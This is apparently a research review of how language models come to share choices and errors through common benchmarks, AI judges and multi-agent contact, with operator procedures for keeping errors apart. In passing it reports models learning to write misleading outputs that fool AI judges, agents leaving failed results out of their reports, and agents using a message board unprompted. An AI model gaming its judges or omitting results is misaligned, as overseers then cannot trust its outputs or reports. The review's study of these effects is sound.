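Common text probably explains some of the agreement, but word frequency alone does not. The most common answer was also the one used most often in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories. The answer "serendipity" suggests one way machine-written text could contribute. OLMo 3.1 32B never gave it as a base model but did so in 14% of answers after supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data included an artificial tool for picking random words, which returned "serendipity" most often. Parikh treats this as a correlation because nobody has retrained the model without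 those examples.

### Matching choices and matching errors

"Oak" is a correct answer, so 105 models that all say it have made no mistake. The census therefore cannot measure how often models fail together. An unusual answer is also no sign of better judgment. In 32% of cases, Phi-4 gave an answer that no other model gave, but in a sample of 22 of these answers, only 15 were valid, and the invalid ones included "barometer" as a type of weather.

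The census is more directly relevant to whether research agents try competing approaches. If each agent starts with the first method it generates, they may all pick the same one and leave a better one untested, even though none of them has made an error. Asking models for something different may only lead them to agree on another answer. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. However, Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting increased the measured diversity of metaphors, so the effect may depend on the task and the wording.

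Shared preferences and shared errors could still have the same causes. Tieman and Markou found that models with less similar chat responses also shared slightly fewer wrong answers, which suggests they might, but the link was weak. Giving the census models difficult questions with known answers would show whether those that agree on trees and tools also make the same mistakes.

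## Checking what shared benchmarks and AI judges select for

Two developers who share no weights, teacher model or training text may still use the same benchmark to decide which models to keep, which can make their models more alike. Developers release the versions that score well and copy methods that raised other developers' scores. They also tend to stop working on a weakness once their benchmark score stops improving.

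### How selection spreads an error

Suppose a test has 200 questions and its answer key is wrong on ten of them. Developers A and B have each trained two candidate models. On those ten questions, every candidate gives either the true answer or the key's wrong one.

| Candidate | Right on the 190 sound questions | Matches the key on the 10 faulty ones | Test score | Truly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
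| A1 | 170 | 0 | 170 | 180 |
| A2 | 165 | 8 | 173 | 167 |
| B1 | 168 | 1 | 169 | 177 |
| B2 | 164 | 9 | 173 | 165 |

Both developers keep their second candidate, which scores higher but is less accurate. A2 and B2 give the same wrong answer to at least seven of the ten faulty questions, while A1 and B1 share no errors on them.

If the key's errors are unrelated slips, this does little harm outside the test, because users will rarely ask those ten questions. Errors that follow a pattern are worse. Suppose the key wrongly favours short answers, and one candidate in four has a habit of giving them, which always puts it ahead of candidates without the habit. The chance that both developers choose a candidate with the habit is 6% if each picks at random, but 81% if each keeps the best of eight.

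Real answer keys contain patterns like this. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, compared the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. Stronger models usually match the key more often than weaker ones, so a question on which they match it less often probably has a wrong key. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong key. Many of the errors came from mechanical labelling rules, including one that pairs a short "correct" answer with a detailed "wrong" one. Others were copied unchanged from older benchmarks, so a developer who switches to a newer benchmark may encounter the same errors.

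If strong models share a misconception, this method will make a correct key look wrong. The 95% figure does not rule this out because it rests on the judgments of other strong models. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes a safer procedure, in which a panel of models picks out suspicious labels and human experts then judge them.

Land and Bikel also tested six reward models, which score answers and are often used to train other models. One of them agreed with the faulty keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have trained on data that overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developer may have tuned it to them, but the answers alone are not enough to tell which.

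### Blind spots, errors and methods

Common tests could give models three things in common, and the evidence for each is different.

| Effect | How it would arise | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spots | No common test covers a weakness, so nobody selects against it | Mostly argued. Researchers have measured how concentrated benchmark use is, but not the gaps it leaves |
| Shared errors | A faulty key or judge rewards the same wrong answers everywhere | Researchers have measured faults in keys, and the spread of judges' errors through training. Selection across companies is still an inference |
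| Shared methods | Developers copy whatever raised scores | Measured in data-science competitions, with mixed results |

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how concentrated dataset use had become in 133 areas of machine-learning research. It used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers use all datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. The median reached 0.60 by 2020, and the estimated rise since 2015 was 0.113 after adjusting for the size and age of each area. Concentration grew more slowly, if at all, in language research. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for over half of all uses.

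*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) reports a newer Gini coefficient of 0.89. This figure measures how unequally influence is spread across language-model benchmarks, based on citations and GitHub stars, so it is not comparable with the 0.60. Both studies count what researchers publish and cite, and neither covers the internal tests that companies use to choose between versions of a model.

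Faults in the tests themselves are easier to measure. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks, though some of these reports will be false alarms. On one coding benchmark, 58% of its findings clearly matched faults that the maintainers had fixed independently. The maintainers' list was incomplete, so some of the other findings may also be correct.

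In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked experts to review 152 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol seemed to fail, drawn from three benchmarks built on public exercises. The experts attributed only four of the failures to the model. The rest came from faulty questions, answer keys or graders. For example, the grader for PHYBench gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 20 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro on PHYBench before corrections, but both scored about 90% afterwards. A developer who selected models with the original grader would have favoured those that wrote formulas in the same form as the key.

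Faulty answer keys do not always change which model wins, because a question that every model is marked wrong on lowers all their scores equally. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that accepting corrected labels on an image benchmark raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%, but the ranking of 103 models barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.90). *BenchMarker* (2026) reports that badly written multiple-choice questions moved models by up to two places. Small shifts can still matter because developers often choose between versions that are nearly tied. When the leaders are within a point of each other, as *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* notes, a few percent of wrong labels can decide the order.

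### Similar methods in data-science competitions

*AgentExpt* (2025) found that the reuse rate for baselines, the existing methods against which AI papers compare new ones, has stayed above 70% in recent years. This shows that researchers compare their work against the same methods, but not that their new methods are alike.

Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, looked at the methods themselves, using 61,565 programs that contestants published on Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Kaggle hosts competitions in which everyone builds a model for the same task. Burtch measured similarity in two ways:

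- **Similarity of code.** This measure counts the words and symbols in each program, singly and in adjacent pairs, and gives more weight to rare ones. Programs that use the same variable names look similar even if they work differently.
- **Similarity of meaning.** A model trained to find code that does a given job turns each program into a list of numbers. Programs that take the same approach get similar lists, whatever their variables are called.

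Burtch checked both measures on 25 artificial programs that combined five methods with five naming styles. The meaning-based measure gave an average distance of 0.03 between programs with the same method but different names, and 0.27 between programs with the same names but different methods. The code-based measure gave 0.75 and 0.10 for the same comparisons.

Burtch found that contestants' code grew more alike after ChatGPT's release, but found no significant change in their approaches. The clearest convergence was in the random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a program's random steps repeatable. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs that set a seed used 42. Burtch suggests that people choose the approach themselves and leave details like the seed to an AI assistant. If so, approaches may converge more when AI agents choose those too.

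Kaggle competitions can also show whether similar methods fail together. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test data during a competition, but the final ranking uses a private part. A large drop from the public score to the private score means that contestants fitted their models too closely to the public scores. Across 129 competitions, Burtch found larger drops where the published programs were more alike. Burtch measured the drop only for teams that had published no code, to keep it separate from the measurement of similarity.

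The link between similarity and the drop is fragile. With controls for the number of teams, the prize, the year and the subject, similarity of meaning predicted the drop (P = 0.03) and similarity of code nearly did (P = 0.06). When Burtch entered both measures together, the estimate for meaning fell by about a fifth and the estimate for code by more than half, and neither was significant (P = 0.11 and 0.45). The two measures are too closely correlated to separate their effects with 129 competitions, but their average still predicted the drop (P = 0.02). The link comes from severe drops, which were about twice as common in the most uniform competitions. The typical uniform competition did no worse than the typical diverse one.

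The cause is also uncertain, because most of the variation in similarity came from differences between the competitions' tasks. A small, noisy dataset might limit which methods work and also make scores fall. The study is weak evidence that similar methods overfit together, and it does not show that AI assistants caused any of the drops.

### What an AI judge can't credit

When a task has no answer key, developers often use another model as the judge. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, judges overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones, and they often gave an especially large advantage to models from their own company or with the same architecture.

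Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and accepts only answers that match its own. Both weaker models below are right on 60 of those 80 and wrong on the 20 that the judge misses.

| Model | Truly right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, unrelated to the judge | 60 | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| Weaker, related to the judge | 60 | 60 | 18 | 78 |
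| Stronger | 90 | 80 | 6 | 86 |
| Perfect | 100 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The model related to the judge gains six points because it repeats more of the judge's mistakes. The perfect model repeats none of them, so it scores below the 90% model, and a developer who relied on this judge would reject the best model. Kim and colleagues advise checking each combination of judge and model against questions with known answers.

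A judge can also favour a model trained on its output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained student models on text from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the students. In most pairings, each judge favoured its own student more than the other judge did, but the bias was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The judges compared open-ended responses, so their preferences may reflect style more than shared factual mistakes.

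### When the judge supplies the reward

Judges have more influence when developers use their verdicts as training rewards. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs with two small models, one Qwen and one Llama. The models answered factual questions and earned 1 point for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know".

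A judge's isolated mistakes hardly spread to new questions. On training questions, a judge rewarded its student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the gap was only 3 points, because the students had memorised the wrong answers one at a time.

When a judge rejected correct answers to one kind of question, Llama did learn to refuse other questions of that kind. The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama answered correctly. A strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known, but still named those of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it had not forgotten them. In a separate test with a grader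 as lenient as the answer key, changing only the verdicts on those twelve answers raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

This is the closest thing to direct evidence that graders can give models with different weights similar errors. Each student was trained separately with each of four strict judges from different labs. The Llama students refused to name 89–98% of the former-state capitals they could name before training, and the Qwen students 53–82%. Combining judges did not help, because the judges marked down the same answers. After training on a majority vote of five judges, the two students still refused 85% and 95%. Overall accuracy and refusal rates looked normal, so a developer who monitored only those figures would have missed the problem.

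A refusal does less harm than a shared wrong answer, since it at least warns the user. But if every model refuses the same questions, users can't get the answer from another model. The effect also depends on how strict the judge is. At its default setting, the judge caused no such refusals, but the models trained with it never learned to admit uncertainty. These models were small and all trained on the same questions, so the size of the effect may differ in frontier models.

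Models can also come to share faults by learning to exploit their judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained with reasoning judges learned to write misleading outputs that also scored well on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark with an AI judge. A trick that works on one judge may therefore work on others, and developers who use different judges could all reward it.

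These effects could compound. Developers keep the models that AI judges score highly, and some of those models later become judges themselves. This feedback is plausible but unmeasured, because Yue and Vance trained only one generation of student models.

They also tried a reward that needs no judge. The student earned points for giving the answer that most of its samples from before training agreed on, and for saying "I don't know" where those samples disagreed. It did about as well on new questions as a student trained with the answer key, and kept about nine in ten of the capitals. This method avoids training the student on another model's uncertainty, but it cannot correct a mistake that the student makes consistently.

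### The case for common tests

Determining which of two models is better at a task requires a common test. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) explain in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a test score estimates how well a model would do on new questions of the same kind if the test questions are independent of the models, drawn at random from the relevant population, and numerous enough. Broader conclusions, such as progress in a whole field, need further assumptions. Reusing a test makes its questions less independent of the models, because developers choose later models based on earlier scores.

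Shared benchmarks also help people find errors, both in the models and in the benchmarks themselves. The audits of physics questions and answer keys were possible because outsiders could run many models on the same questions and compare the results. A corrected key can also reveal memorisation, because a model that had learned the old key would score lower on the questions whose answers changed.

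Similarity between models also has a benefit here, because it can reduce the harm from reusing a test set. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) examined why popular image benchmarks remained useful after years of reuse. It compared 66 image classifiers and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent.

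Suppose a developer tests 20 models on 1,000 questions, and each model's true accuracy is 80%. If their errors are independent, the best score will be about 2.4 points too high on average, through luck alone. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, luck affects the models in much the same way, and the best score will be only about 1.2 points too high on average. Mania and colleagues calculated that the similarity they observed let a test give reliable scores for about four times as many models, provided nobody used earlier scores to design later models.

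This protects only against lucky scores. If the answer key has a consistent error, a model that makes the same error will also score well on a fresh test whose key repeats it. A stable ranking therefore doesn't show that the models err independently, and it may partly result from their similarity.

### Rotating, private and rival tests

No study seems to directly compare the main alternatives to a fixed public test, but the earlier example allows a rough comparison. In that example, one candidate in four has a habit that the faulty answer key rewards, and each developer chooses among eight candidates.

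| Test design | Chance that both developers keep a model with the habit |
|---|---|
| Fixed public test | 81% |
| New questions each round, with the same labelling rule | 81% |
| Private questions, but developers can score every candidate | 81% |
| Private questions, scored only after each developer has chosen at random | 6% |
| Rival tests, where B's test neither rewards nor penalises the habit | 22% |
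| Rival tests, where B's test penalises the habit | Under 0.01% |

Rotating the questions stops models from memorising answers, but it does not remove a fault in how questions are written or graded. It also makes scores from different rounds harder to compare.

A private test keeps its questions out of training data, but developers can still select models that match the test's errors if they can submit unlimited candidates. Limiting each developer to one submission per release largely prevents this. Secrecy also makes a test's faults harder to find. Ansari and colleagues had no access to the official answers for CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, so experts had to derive their own. With the questions unchanged, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on 56 of the 70 problems under the new answers and grading, compared with a published 32.3% on all 70. Someone outside the organization that runs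 a private test should therefore audit its answer key.

Of these designs, only rival tests can push developers in different directions. In a simulation by Cebrian and colleagues, introducing new benchmarks more often made influence less concentrated in a few benchmarks, while stronger penalties for overfitting had little effect. Adding benchmarks rapidly could also make it harder for the field to agree on how to compare models. The simulation covered only the influence of benchmarks, so it does not show that models' errors would diverge.

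A sensible compromise is for each developer to use a different test to choose among its candidate models, then submit the chosen model once to a common private test for comparison. The developers' own tests need separate sources of questions and separate grading methods. Two tests from different organisations can have the same faults if both include questions from the same older benchmark, or if their answer keys were written by AI judges that are unreliable on the same questions.

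## Deciding when models should see one another's answers

Operators decide whether deployed models see one another's answers. In the simulations of scientists, too much contact could cause lock-in. Language models can also adopt one another's arbitrary choices, but how often they do depends on the task and on what they share.

### Following the crowd

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts a 2006 experiment in which people chose unfamiliar songs. The study used 13 models, each playing thousands of agents with different personas. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some runs, it also saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song.

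Seeing the counts changed the outcome for every model. On a standard measure of the difference between distributions, the agents' choices moved about nine times as far from their independent choices as people's did in the original experiment, or four times as far when the songs were also sorted by popularity. The comparison is rough, because people listened to real music and the agents only read lyrics. Parallel runs of the same model also produced different hits. In all 13 models, when songs were sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted those of the next 690 better than the songs' independent appeal did.

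This resembles lock-in, because a song that nobody picks gets no new recommendations, just as an abandoned drug gets no new trials. But the experiment doesn't show how often a group would settle on a false claim, because picking a popular song is not an error. Models with higher scores on a general ability index herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level of herding when the songs were sorted.

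*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) criticises an earlier kind of herding test, in which a single model reads a ready-made tally of other agents' answers. Frontier models tended to recognise the tally as part of a conformity experiment. When agents had to work out one another's opinions from a round-table discussion, herding fell significantly and in some setups disappeared. Hashemi and colleagues used counts from real earlier agents, which answers part of this criticism, but their agents still read explicit tallies.

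An operator can test for herding before running a large group of agents. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) used tests of a single agent to predict how far posts would spread through a network. The predictions worked only if those tests showed the agent how many of its contacts had already shared the post.

### Evidence, conclusions and confidence

An agent looking for a bug might pass on evidence ("the program crashes when the input is empty"), a conclusion ("the bug is in the parser") or its confidence ("90% sure"). Other agents can weigh the evidence themselves, but if they see only conclusions, they can only count how many agents reached each one. A confidence figure helps only if confident agents are right more often.

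In *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025) varied how much 100 linked agents could tell one another. Each agent was a copy of a small Llama model with its own documents, and only 35% were certain to get text that supported the right answer. The table shows the average share of agents with the right answer after ten rounds.

| Questions about | Answers only | Up to 50 tokens | Up to 100 tokens |
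|---|---|---|---|
| News events | 59% | 62% | 66% |
| Fiction | 54% | 63% | 70% |
| Facts newer than the model's training | 46% | 51% | 54% |

The averages rose modestly, but for news and fiction the spread around them shrank from about 41 percentage points to 5. The wider spread suggests that networks exchanging only answers often ended up either mostly right or mostly wrong. When messages could run to 100 tokens, 10–16% of agents ended by saying they did not know, while none did when they exchanged only answers. Networks also did better when the best-connected agents had the correct documents.

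Explanations add less when all the agents have the same information. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions. When the copies disagreed, each answered again under three separate conditions: alone, with the others' answers, and with the others' answers and reasoning.

Agents changed 37% of their answers when they saw nothing from the others, so counting all changed answers greatly overstates peer influence. Of the answers that stayed the same in that condition, 29% switched to another agent's answer when the agent could see it. The majority vote was right on 76.2% of all questions at first. Its accuracy rose to 77.35% both when the agents reconsidered alone and when they saw one another's full reasoning, which used 57% more tokens. Compared with reconsidering alone, seeing the reasoning corrected 107 group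 answers and made another 107 wrong.

Shared errors help explain why the exchange achieved so little. About half of the wrong answers that agents kept when reconsidering alone were on questions that none of the other four copies had got right. Hao and colleagues also constructed sets of four peer answers to see how many right ones an agent needed. One was rarely enough, as agents then answered correctly 14% of the time, compared with 61% with two and 89% with three. The test covered a single round with one main model, and rates of changing answers varied widely between models.

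Agents with different information may also fail to mention it. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the group needs facts that only some members have. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) turned these tasks into a benchmark for language models. Human groups spend more time on facts that everyone knows, and *Consilience* (2026) reports that groups of models share many of human groups' failures. Adding agents or rounds does not guarantee that the missing facts come up.

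Confidence is the least useful of the three in current tests. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), agents' confidence in the second round of a debate correlated at 0.69 with their first-round confidence, but at only 0.10 with whether they were right. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that 78.5% to 95.6% of confidence scores, depending on the model, were the maximum, 100, so weighting votes by them changes little. In one test, a Ministral model reported 98% confidence on average after debate but was right 14% of the time. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes training agents to report calibrated confidence and to use one another's. Without such training, an operator has little reason to share the scores between models.

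### When more contact helps

Too little contact between agents can also make a search fail. *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) works out how many others each agent must hear from to keep wrong hypotheses from multiplying.

Suppose a system fails only under a certain combination of settings. Each agent keeps a list of candidate combinations. In every round it tests some of them, drops those that fail the test, and extends each survivor in several ways by adding another setting. Extending candidates is called branching, and dropping them is called pruning. Test results from other agents prune the list further. Ignoring the agent's own tests, the number of wrong candidates is multiplied each round by

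growth factor = b × (1 − mq)^d

Here b is the number of extensions per survivor, m is the number of tests per agent, q is the chance that one reported result rules out a given wrong candidate, and d is the number of agents that report to each agent. The critical communication degree is the value of d at which the factor equals 1.

If b = 2, m = 1 and q = 10%, an isolated agent's wrong candidates double every round. With six contacts, they still grow by a factor of 1.06 per round. A seventh contact lowers that factor to 0.96, so the wrong candidates slowly die out and the search narrows.

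The value of contact depends on how much one agent's result tells the others. Zheng and colleagues distinguish four kinds of search:

- **Needle.** Each candidate stands alone, as with password guesses. Sharing results prevents repeated guesses, but a wrong guess reveals nothing about the rest, and there is no critical degree.
- **Chain.** Each step depends on the previous one, as when every clue gives the location of the next. Extra contact cannot shorten the chain.
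- **Hierarchical.** Agents narrow a problem down from the general to the particular, for example from a faulty machine to a faulty part. A result prunes only its own branch. Agents spread over more branches as they go deeper, so they need more contacts in longer searches.
- **Factorizable.** The same component appears in many candidates, as in the example of settings. Ruling it out removes all of them at once. Deeper candidates have more components that a result could rule out, so longer searches need fewer contacts.

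The experiments tested 40 agents on three tasks, all factorizable searches: solving an artificial puzzle, finding a fault in aircraft collision-avoidance software, and identifying a law of motion built from four of 16 possible terms. Rule-based agents that shared every result matched the theory closely on all three, although they needed about 17% more contacts than predicted to identify the law of motion.

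The researchers then replaced the rule-based agents with language models. In one condition, the system passed on every result automatically. In another, the agents were told to work as a team but chose what to report. The table gives the critical degree for the aircraft task, where the theory predicted 10.9. The reporting rates cover all three tasks and come from the condition where agents chose.

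| Model | Failed tests reported | Successful tests reported | Contacts needed, automatic reports | Contacts needed, free reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 52% | 66% | 12.8 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36% | 50% | 12.9 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 73% | 80% | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 84% | 10.1 | 13.7 |

The agents almost never misreported a result, but they often left results out. Three of the four models omitted failures more often than successes, even though reported failures let other agents shorten their lists. Across models and tasks, groups that reported less needed more contacts (a correlation of −0.91). The estimates come from six puzzles per task, and those for free reporting are especially imprecise.

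The agents also duplicated one another's work. When GPT-6 Luna used more reasoning effort, the group tested fewer different components in the aircraft task (11.3 on average, down from 25.5), and the critical degree usually rose. Zheng and colleagues call this herding, but 40 copies of one model may instead arrive at the same promising test through their own reasoning. More reasoning often made individual agents more likely to finish the search, and did not make them less likely to. The critical degree can therefore rise, meaning that the group gains less from contact, even as its members improve.

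### Working alone first

Letting models see one another's answers early is more harmful when the goal is a range of ideas. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, groups of agents wrote research proposals on 20 topics, with 50 discussions per topic in each setting. Some groups talked from the start, and others worked in subgroups. A third set used the nominal group technique, a method from research on human brainstorming in which everyone writes down ideas before seeing anyone else's.

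Ideas were most varied at the start when agents wrote alone first. Working in subgroups restored variety midway and kept up more critical exchanges in the second half. Judged quality differed only modestly, but the judge was DeepSeek-V3, which also wrote most of the proposals, and human experts checked only the measures of variety. With OpenAI's o1-mini, however, subgroups seemed to reduce variety. Adding agents helped much less than separating them. Going from three agents to seven raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

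Keeping agents separate does not help if they all start with the same idea. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) gave Mason and Watts's search problem to groups of 16 agents running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The agents searched a grid for the highest payoff over 15 rounds, and each saw the results of three neighbours. Before seeing any results, they chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 cases.

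Adding one sentence that told agents to make their first choice at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points out of 100. The best of eight networks beat the worst by less than three points. Networks with shorter paths between agents did better, as in Mason and Watts's human experiment, but the effect was clear only when the first choices were random. It had disappeared by the final round, because most agents had gathered in the same area. The agents copied neighbours in 77–86% of moves, compared with 54% for people, and their copying was less closely linked to success.

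In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) compared how much agents' opinions converge when they talk with how much they converge alone. Groups of 25 agents, all running the same small open-weight model, discussed contested topics such as immigration for ten rounds. In matching solo runs, the same agents reread only their own earlier text. The variance in opinions fell by 44% on average in the solo runs and by 70% to 86% in the groups, depending on the network. The groups ended with less varied opinions than the solo agents in 98 of 108 runs. In 53 runs, every agent that still held an opinion was on the same side.

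The agents' opinions became less diverse even though they saw one another's reasoning without opinion labels or confidence scores, so sharing only reasons is not enough to preserve diversity. Between 62% and 69% of the loss of diversity occurred by the second round. Three sets of prompts designed to protect minority views mostly delayed the loss by about a round.

Fadel and colleagues "claim no effect of structure", but they did not rule out that the network matters. Fully connected groups ended with less variety than groups in a sparser small-world network, where most links are local. The two networks differed in both the number and the arrangement of links, so the experiment could not show which mattered. The difference in variety was also no longer significant when the researchers used the agents' declared opinions instead of those a separate model read from their text.

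### Why the results differ by task

Contact is most useful when messages contain reliable information that the recipients lack. Zheng and colleagues' search meets both conditions, because one agent's result can rule out candidates on other agents' lists and the theory assumes that no test is wrong. The opinion groups had no outside information to share, so more discussion could only rearrange what the model had already learned. The song counts carried a little information about the lyrics, but later counts partly repeated earlier ones.

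Sharing results is riskier when tests can be wrong. Suppose each of 40 agents tests the right hypothesis once, and each test has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If the agents work separately, a false rejection misleads only the agent that got it. If they share every result and permanently drop any hypothesis that fails, there is a 33% chance that all 40 lose the right one. The same danger appears in Zollman's simulations, where unlucky trials can lead everyone to abandon the better drug. Requiring a second test before anyone drops a hypothesis would reduce this risk without hiding results, provided the two tests don't share a flaw.

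The difference between tasks may also explain why stronger reasoning reduced herding in the song experiment but increased overlap in the search. An agent that reasons more about lyrics may rely less on a popularity count. In a search with one obviously informative test, better reasoning leads every copy of the model to that test. Hiding the agents' answers from one another would help only with herding, because the overlap comes from the agents' similarity rather than from contact between them.

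### Agents that hold rival theories

A group can also share too little about its conclusions. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates pluralist agents, which hold rival theories at once, with a separate set of predictions and degree of support for each. A monist agent has only one set of predictions, so contrary evidence changes those predictions but never makes the agent switch theories.

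The example is the 18th-century dispute over combustion. In the simplified version, the phlogiston theory predicts that a solid loses mass when burnt, the oxygen theory predicts that it gains mass, and both predict the same uptake of gas. In one simulation, solids gained mass, but eight agents saw only the gas and eight saw only the mass. When the agents shared only their predictions under each theory, the gas observers came to favour the phlogiston theory and the mass observers came to favour the oxygen theory. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups favoured the oxygen theory.

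In another simulation, 24 agents first saw solids lose mass, and then the evidence reversed. Four agents saw the new evidence clearly, while the other 20 saw only faint signs of it. Those 20 moved almost completely to the oxygen theory when agents shared their support, but not within the simulation's 600 rounds when agents kept it private. Sharing only predictions made the 20 slightly more accurate, but they changed theory even more slowly than with no communication. Sharing both support and predictions worked best.

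Support for a theory is a kind of verdict, so this result is a reason to let models share verdicts eventually. Sharing was safe in the simulation because the four well-informed agents had good evidence and each agent moved its support only 2% of the way towards the group's average per round. If the four had used a faulty scale, sharing would have spread the wrong theory. The agents were also equations with two theories built in, and Hallgren and colleagues leave open how well language models can keep rival theories separate.

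### A procedure for operators

The procedure below suits a group of agents that has to settle a question or choose a line of research. No experiment described here tested the whole procedure, and some steps have stronger evidence than others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Have each agent answer alone, and record the answer | Good for variety of ideas, which was highest when agents wrote first. Weaker for accuracy |
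| 2. Share test results and source material, including failures | Good for factorizable searches, where automatic reports reduced the contact needed. Mixed for discussions in which agents have the same information |
| 3. Delay verdicts, tallies and confidence scores | Indirect. Visible tallies caused herding, but these studies did not compare early with late sharing of verdicts |
| 4. Keep the first answers for audit | No direct test of whether audits improve decisions, but nobody can measure the effect of contact without these answers |

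The operator first has to close any shared channels, because *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) reports that frontier agents may use a message board without being instructed to. If the recorded answers are nearly identical, the operator should vary the starting points or the models before going further, because exchanging identical answers adds nothing.

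For the second step, the system should send results automatically instead of leaving agents to choose what to report. A useful report includes what the agent tested, how, and what happened, so that others can repeat a doubtful test. When agents do share verdicts, they should say how much support each rival theory has and cite the evidence, so that others can notice when several verdicts rest on the same experiment.

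An audit compares first and final answers on questions whose correct answers later become known, counting how many group decisions changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. Some agents should also answer again without seeing anything from the others, because Hao and colleagues' agents changed more than a third of their answers when they did this. If the group does no better than the agents that answered again alone, the operator can drop the exchange and save its cost.

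## Choosing models and rules that keep errors apart

An operator wants a second model to review the answers of model A, which gets 15 of every 100 questions wrong. Model B is related to A and also gets 15 wrong, including 12 that A misses. Model C comes from an unrelated developer and gets 20 wrong, including only 5 that A misses. The reviewer answers each question itself and objects whenever its answer differs from A's. For simplicity, this example assumes that when two models miss the same question, they give the same wrong answer.

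| Reviewer | A's errors exposed | False alarms | A's errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| C | 10 | 15 | 5 |

C is less accurate than B, but it exposes more than three times as many errors. It also raises five times as many false alarms, so the better choice depends on what happens after an objection.

Suppose a person checks every disputed answer and always settles it correctly. C then removes seven more errors than B but requires 19 more checks (25 instead of 6). C is the better choice if removing an error is worth more than about 2.7 checks. B is better if it is worth between 2 and 2.7 checks, and below that neither reviewer is worth using.

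B is also better if the person has time to check only a few answers, because half of B's disagreements are right, compared with 40% of C's. Someone who can check only six disputed answers per 100 questions will catch all three errors that B exposes, but only 2.4 on average with C. Someone who can check eight or more will catch more errors with C.

If nobody is available to settle disputes, the system can withhold the disputed answers. With B as the reviewer, it gives 94 answers, of which 12.8% are wrong, while with C it gives 75, of which 6.7% are wrong. The worst rule is to accept the reviewer's answer whenever the two models disagree, because the system then has the reviewer's error rate. With C, this would raise the number of errors from 15 to 20.

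### Choosing models without an answer key

An operator can work out these numbers only from questions with known answers. Before that, Tieman and Markou's comparison of ordinary chat responses can help to shortlist models. It starts from a standard measure of how well two texts compress together:

distance = [C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

C(x) is the size of text x after compression, and xy is texts x and y joined together. Suppose two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they compress to 700 bytes together, the distance is 0.6. If they share no patterns, they compress to about 900 bytes together and the distance is about 1.

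This raw distance was a poor guide because models that were further apart shared slightly more wrong answers. Tieman and Markou suspect that it partly reflects vocabulary and formatting, which models may share for reasons unrelated to how they solve problems. To correct for this, they made 20 copies of each response with its bytes in random order, which kept its length and characters but removed its structure. For each prompt, they fitted a regression across all 703 pairs of models to predict the distance between the original responses from the distance between the shuffled ones. A pair's score is its actual distance minus the predicted distance, averaged over 100 prompts.

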